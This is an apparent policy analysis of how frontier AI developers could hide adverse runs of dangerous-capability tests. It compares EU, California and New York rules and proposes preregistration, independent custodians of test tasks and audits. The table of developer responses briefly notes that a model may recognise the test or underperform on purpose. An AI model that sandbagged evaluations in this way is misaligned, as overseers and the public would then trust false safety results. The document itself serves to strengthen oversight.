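The separation between the compliance document and the voluntary policy matters because California penalises a developer for breaking its "own frontier AI framework". If that term covers only the compliance document, a stricter promise in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable in the same way. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company that falsely claimed to follow such practices could still violate the ban on misleading statements.

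### Six runs and one reported result

Suppose a developer runs the same 100-task test of dangerous ability six times on one model, with an alert threshold of 41.8 percent. All six runs are valid, and the scores are 49, 52, 47, 51, 46 and 41 percent. The developer reports only the last score, the only one below the threshold, although the average is 47.7 percent.

| Question | EU Code | California | New York, from 2027 |
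|---|---|---|---|
| Does the first adverse run rule out an unchanged rerun? | Only if the developer determines that the risk is unacceptable | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so |
| Must it report all six runs? | Yes, on the most natural reading | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Who receives the required results? | The AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary |
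| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

Under the Code, the five adverse results are plainly relevant to understanding the risk, so a developer that left them out of its report would breach its commitment. The developer could claim they were preliminary checks, but quick tests during development are still model evaluations under the Code, even though they need not meet its full standards. Samwald and colleagues also ask for the Code to be read in light of its purpose, which makes it hard to defend a reading that lets the developer hide five adverse runs. If the AI Office then asked for all the results, a developer that sent only one would risk a fine for an incomplete answer.

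A company that has not signed the Code has not promised to report all results. It must still evaluate its models under the AI Act and answer the AI Office's questions, but the Office has to know what to ask.

In California, the outcome would depend on the exact wording of the developer's framework. If the framework promised to average all runs, the violation would be clear. Otherwise, the attorney general would have to show that the published score was materially misleading, and the developer could argue that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. The same would apply in New York from January 2027, unless the new office had by then required developers to report every run.

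In each case, the authorities would first have to find out about the other five runs. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report suspected violations to the attorney general, and it bars contracts that would stop them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the EU has a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section of its own.

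## Proposals for stronger rules and the evidence for them

Several proposals would make it harder for developers to hide test runs, or would remove any benefit from hiding them. Most of the ideas come from medicine and psychology, where researchers have long had similar reasons to report only their best results.

### A test plan registered before the first run

Under a preregistration rule, a developer would write down the tasks, the number of runs, the scoring and the alert threshold before testing a model, and file this plan where the developer cannot alter it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, recommends that auditors specify their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they know the results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) would also have testers register the lowest failure rate their test should be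 able to detect. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a step-by-step protocol for AI tests of all kinds. Testers can still depart from a registered plan, but they have to document and justify each deviation.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, calls on developers to state the number of runs, what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they preregistered those criteria. It does not require preregistration, but a developer that hadn't preregistered would be expected to say so, and readers would then know how to weigh the result.

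Publishing a plan together with the results doesn't prove that the plan came first. *PRML*, an open-source tool, computes a short digital fingerprint of the plan before the run and gets an independent service to time-stamp it. If anyone later changes a single character of the plan, the fingerprint no longer matches. The plan can stay secret until the test is over. But a developer could time-stamp ten secret plans with different alert thresholds and reveal only the one that suits its score. A public list of plans under each model's name would prevent this, because outsiders could see how many plans exist.

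Researchers can also register a test plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models and registered its datasets, configurations and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026. It then tested six models that came out later, so the researchers could not have seen those models' results before registering. An AI developer could register its plan before training ends, though it could still try out its tests on early checkpoints.

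Hardly anyone preregisters AI tests yet. According to the maker of *PRML*, a study of 635 AI benchmarks found no record of preregistration for any. The maker also read 29 case studies from a Singaporean testing programme and could work out the rule for passing in only three. The maker is seeking funding for the tool, so has an interest in showing that people need it. Official guidance may encourage preregistration. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. PRML's maker says the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to preregistration.

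### Fixed runs, complete logs and fresh tasks

Registering a number of runs does little good if the developer can abandon a run that is going badly without counting it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking the work of AI research agents, gives researchers a fixed error budget. Every official test they start uses part of that budget, even if they never finish the test. Under the same rule, a developer that stopped a safety test halfway because the score looked too high would still have used one of its registered runs.

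Researchers have also planned for faults in advance. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, named a spare model in case one of its chosen models proved unusable. A developer could similarly name a backup grader. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a small study of content-writing software, capped the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt on record. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) requires anyone who proposes a change to the plan to declare whether they have already seen the relevant results. If they have, they must report the results under both the old and the new version of the plan.

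NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends keeping full logs and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. This would make it harder to call an official run a software trial afterwards. NAAIMES also tells testers to record the settings they tried and discarded, and it mentions worst-case statistics as suitable for assessing risk. But it wrote this advice for outside testers, who have less reason to hide a run than developers do.

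*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors randomly sample a developer's logs and track how it uses its computing power, at least at the highest levels of scrutiny. Tracking computing power would probably not expose a hidden test run, because one may cost only a few thousand dollars. It is simpler to withhold the final tasks from the developer so that it cannot secretly rehearse them.

NAAIMES describes using the same data to improve the prompts and to produce the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests, as a starting point, setting aside 20 to 30 percent of the tasks for the final result and not looking at them until the set-up is complete. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes that independent bodies hold these reserved tasks. NIST already runs a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers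 have not seen, Defense One (2026) reports. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet cover the dangers that safety frameworks address.

### A sample protocol for one test

The following protocol combines these rules for one test of hacking ability. The developer considers a score of 50 percent dangerous and accepts an overall 5 percent chance of a false pass. An outside custodian holds the tasks and the log.

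| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Plan | The developer files it with the custodian and lists it publicly before the first official run |
| Model | A helpful-only version of the checkpoint the developer intends to release |
| Set-up | Testers improve it on separate practice tasks, with at least 50 million tokens per attempt, until scores level off, and then freeze it |
| Tasks | 400 new tasks, with another 400 in reserve |
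| Runs | Three, with one attempt at each task |
| Decision | The average of the three runs must be below 45.5 percent |
| Invalid runs | The custodian can replace up to two runs because of a wrong model version, a broken tool or a grader failure, but must decide before anyone sees the score |
| Retest | One, on the reserve tasks, after retraining or if someone discovers a fault too late |
| Unfinished tests | Each counts as a failed test |
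| Disclosure | The developer publishes every run, including invalid ones, with the reasons |

The margin of 4.5 points covers only chance. The three runs use the same tasks, so their results are correlated. With the median correlation of 0.744 that Zhou and colleagues measured, the standard error of the average is:

√(0.25 × (0.744 + 0.256/3) / 400) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

Splitting the 5 percent equally between the two permitted tests gives each a 2.5 percent chance, which corresponds to 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points. Because the retest uses new tasks, the overall 5 percent limit holds even if the developer retrained the model in response to the first result. Experts could lower the alert threshold further to allow for growth and better elicitation, as long as they did so before testing.

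This protocol would rarely stop models that are clearly below the dangerous level. A model with a true rate of 40 percent would pass the first test more than 99 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 43 percent about 87 percent of the time. With only 100 tasks, roughly the size of ProtocolQA, the margin would grow to 8.9 points, and the 40 percent model would pass only about 60 percent of the time. One official test of 1,200 attempts would cost about $12,000 at AISI's average of $10 per attempt, and writing 800 good tasks would probably cost much more.

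The custodian has to decide which runs were faulty before anyone sees the scores. If the developer could look at six scores and declare the three highest invalid, a model exactly at the dangerous level would be about twice as likely to pass.

| What the developer changes after a failed run | Does the protocol stop it? | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, because the custodian holds the tasks | The developer may have kept a copy of the tasks |
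| Prompts or tools | Yes | The set-up may have been weak from the start |
| Scoring | Yes, unless the developer uses its retest | The original grader may have been too strict |
| Tasks | Yes, for this model | The developer can choose harder tasks for its next model |
| Checkpoint | It allows only one retest | The developer may call the checkpoint a new model |
| The model, through retraining | It allows only one retest, on new tasks | The model may recognise the test or underperform on purpose |

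A developer could still run twenty checkpoints on its own practice tasks and register the one with the lowest score. If all twenty are equally capable, the developer gains nothing, because luck on the practice tasks does not carry over to new ones. The protocol offers much less protection if the low score has a lasting cause, such as poor prompts or deliberate underperformance.

The plan's most serious gap is probably that it does not define a new model. OpenAI released several models in the GPT-6 family within three months. If each one counts as new, the developer gets two more official tests with each model. The plan would have to specify how much a model must differ from one that failed before the count starts again.

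### What happened when medicine registered its trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

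Registration is a plausible cause of this drop. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported those trials as successes. A developer makes a similar choice when it picks the most favourable of several runs.

However, Kaplan and Irvin caution that their comparison cannot establish a cause, because they could not separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, so new treatments had less room to improve on it. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, while outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones. Tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation, since the share of trials that used a placebo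 barely changed.

The sample is also small. With 2 successes in 25 trials (8 percent), the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 percent. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (28 percent) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. The 8 percent figure is therefore low even for large trials, and a bigger sample might have shown a smaller drop.

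Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the published results. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 and found discrepancies that called for a correction in 58. The trial reports correctly presented 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

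All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare changes to a trial's outcomes. When Goldacre and colleagues sent them 58 correction letters, the journals published 23, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Some of the changes the team found did not make a treatment look better. The team cites eight earlier studies that examined whether switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results, and it did in half the trials.

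The checkers could find these discrepancies because dated plans existed. Checking each trial took them between one and seven hours. A custodian could do the same for a few official safety tests per model. It would need the right to publish what it found, since a developer might be no more willing than the journals were to print corrections.

### What outside reviewers see today

Anthropic requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model over the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it approves the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30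 days.

Anthropic's policy does not commit it to giving reviewers the logs behind the report, though the company expects to spend some time answering their questions. Reviewers might therefore have to take its word for the number of runs. Anthropic gives the lack of established reviewers as a reason for not requiring more, and GovAI suggests that the company could help create suitable review organisations by committing to work with them.

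Anthropic's roughly annual compliance review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. Because the policy does not specify a number of runs, a reviewer who discovered five unreported runs might not consider them a breach. For models that can automate research, Anthropic intends to collect logs of all critical AI development activities in one place and use AI to search them for problems. If those logs include safety tests, an outsider with access could count the runs, which could make stricter checks easier.

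Results from outside testers, such as METR and government institutes like AISI, do not show how often the developer ran its own tests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside testing takes place under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, so the public often cannot tell what a tester could see.

Assessors who work inside a company may see more. OpenAI has such an arrangement with four organisations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) lists a September 2026 partnership on "embedded evaluation" between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. But Anthropic's policy does not guarantee any outsider a full run history, and OpenAI's assessors may have to ask for one.

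*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance, which differ in how well auditors could detect selective testing. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | How auditors work | Would they detect selective testing? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They largely accept the company's account | Probably not | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | They gather direct evidence over several months | Yes, in the areas they sample | $1 million or more |
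| 3 | They can see all company activities and monitor them continuously | Yes, in most cases | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | They also verify hardware and cryptographic records | Yes, including small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes level 3 as very difficult today and level 4 as infeasible. Level 2 auditors could catch a developer that reports only its best official result, but they could miss a hidden run. If a custodian held the final tasks, hidden runs would be less useful, and this would not require the monitoring that level 4 does.

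Auditors and custodians also need to be independent of the developer. Even if their fee does not depend on the result, they may expect favourable findings to bring them future work. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends moving towards payment arrangements in which auditors do not depend directly on the companies they audit.

### Objections to stricter rules

Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests partly because test plans soon become outdated. But a registered plan has to last only from filing until the result, which could be a few weeks, and the developer can write a new one for the next model. If a better method appears during the test, the developer can report results from both methods. Registration helps much less once models pass every quick test.

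Some faults do require another run. NAAIMES advises testers to start with small trial runs, which should expose many faults before the official test. Other faults, such as the model finding the answers online, appear only when someone reads the records, and by then the testers may know the score. The sample protocol allows a retest in that case, but a developer that has already used its retest would have to treat a possibly safe model as dangerous. This drawback also gives developers a reason to check their tools carefully beforehand.

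Limits on testing could also leave dangers undiscovered. OpenAI's experts found stronger evidence of danger when they continued working after Astra's first successful browser attack. The sample protocol would not have stopped them, because it limits only the official tests that can clear a model. Staff could do as much open-ended testing as they liked, and any sign of danger could still lead to stronger safeguards. But because this extra testing could only count against release, a company might do less of it. Requiring a minimum amount of open-ended testing by outsiders would reduce this problem.

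Detailed logs may contain dangerous instructions or trade secrets. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports, give them to an independent third party, and publish a statement from that party. Counting runs requires less information, so the public log could contain only the date, the model version, the score and any reason for declaring a run invalid. The custodian could delay publishing the log until the model's release.

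Protecting the tasks is harder, because the developer will not want to hand over its model and the custodian will not want to hand over the tasks. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and AISI have tested secure hardware that protects both, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until this works for the largest models, the custodian will often have to send the tasks to the developer's servers and rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. The sample protocol therefore uses new tasks for the retest.
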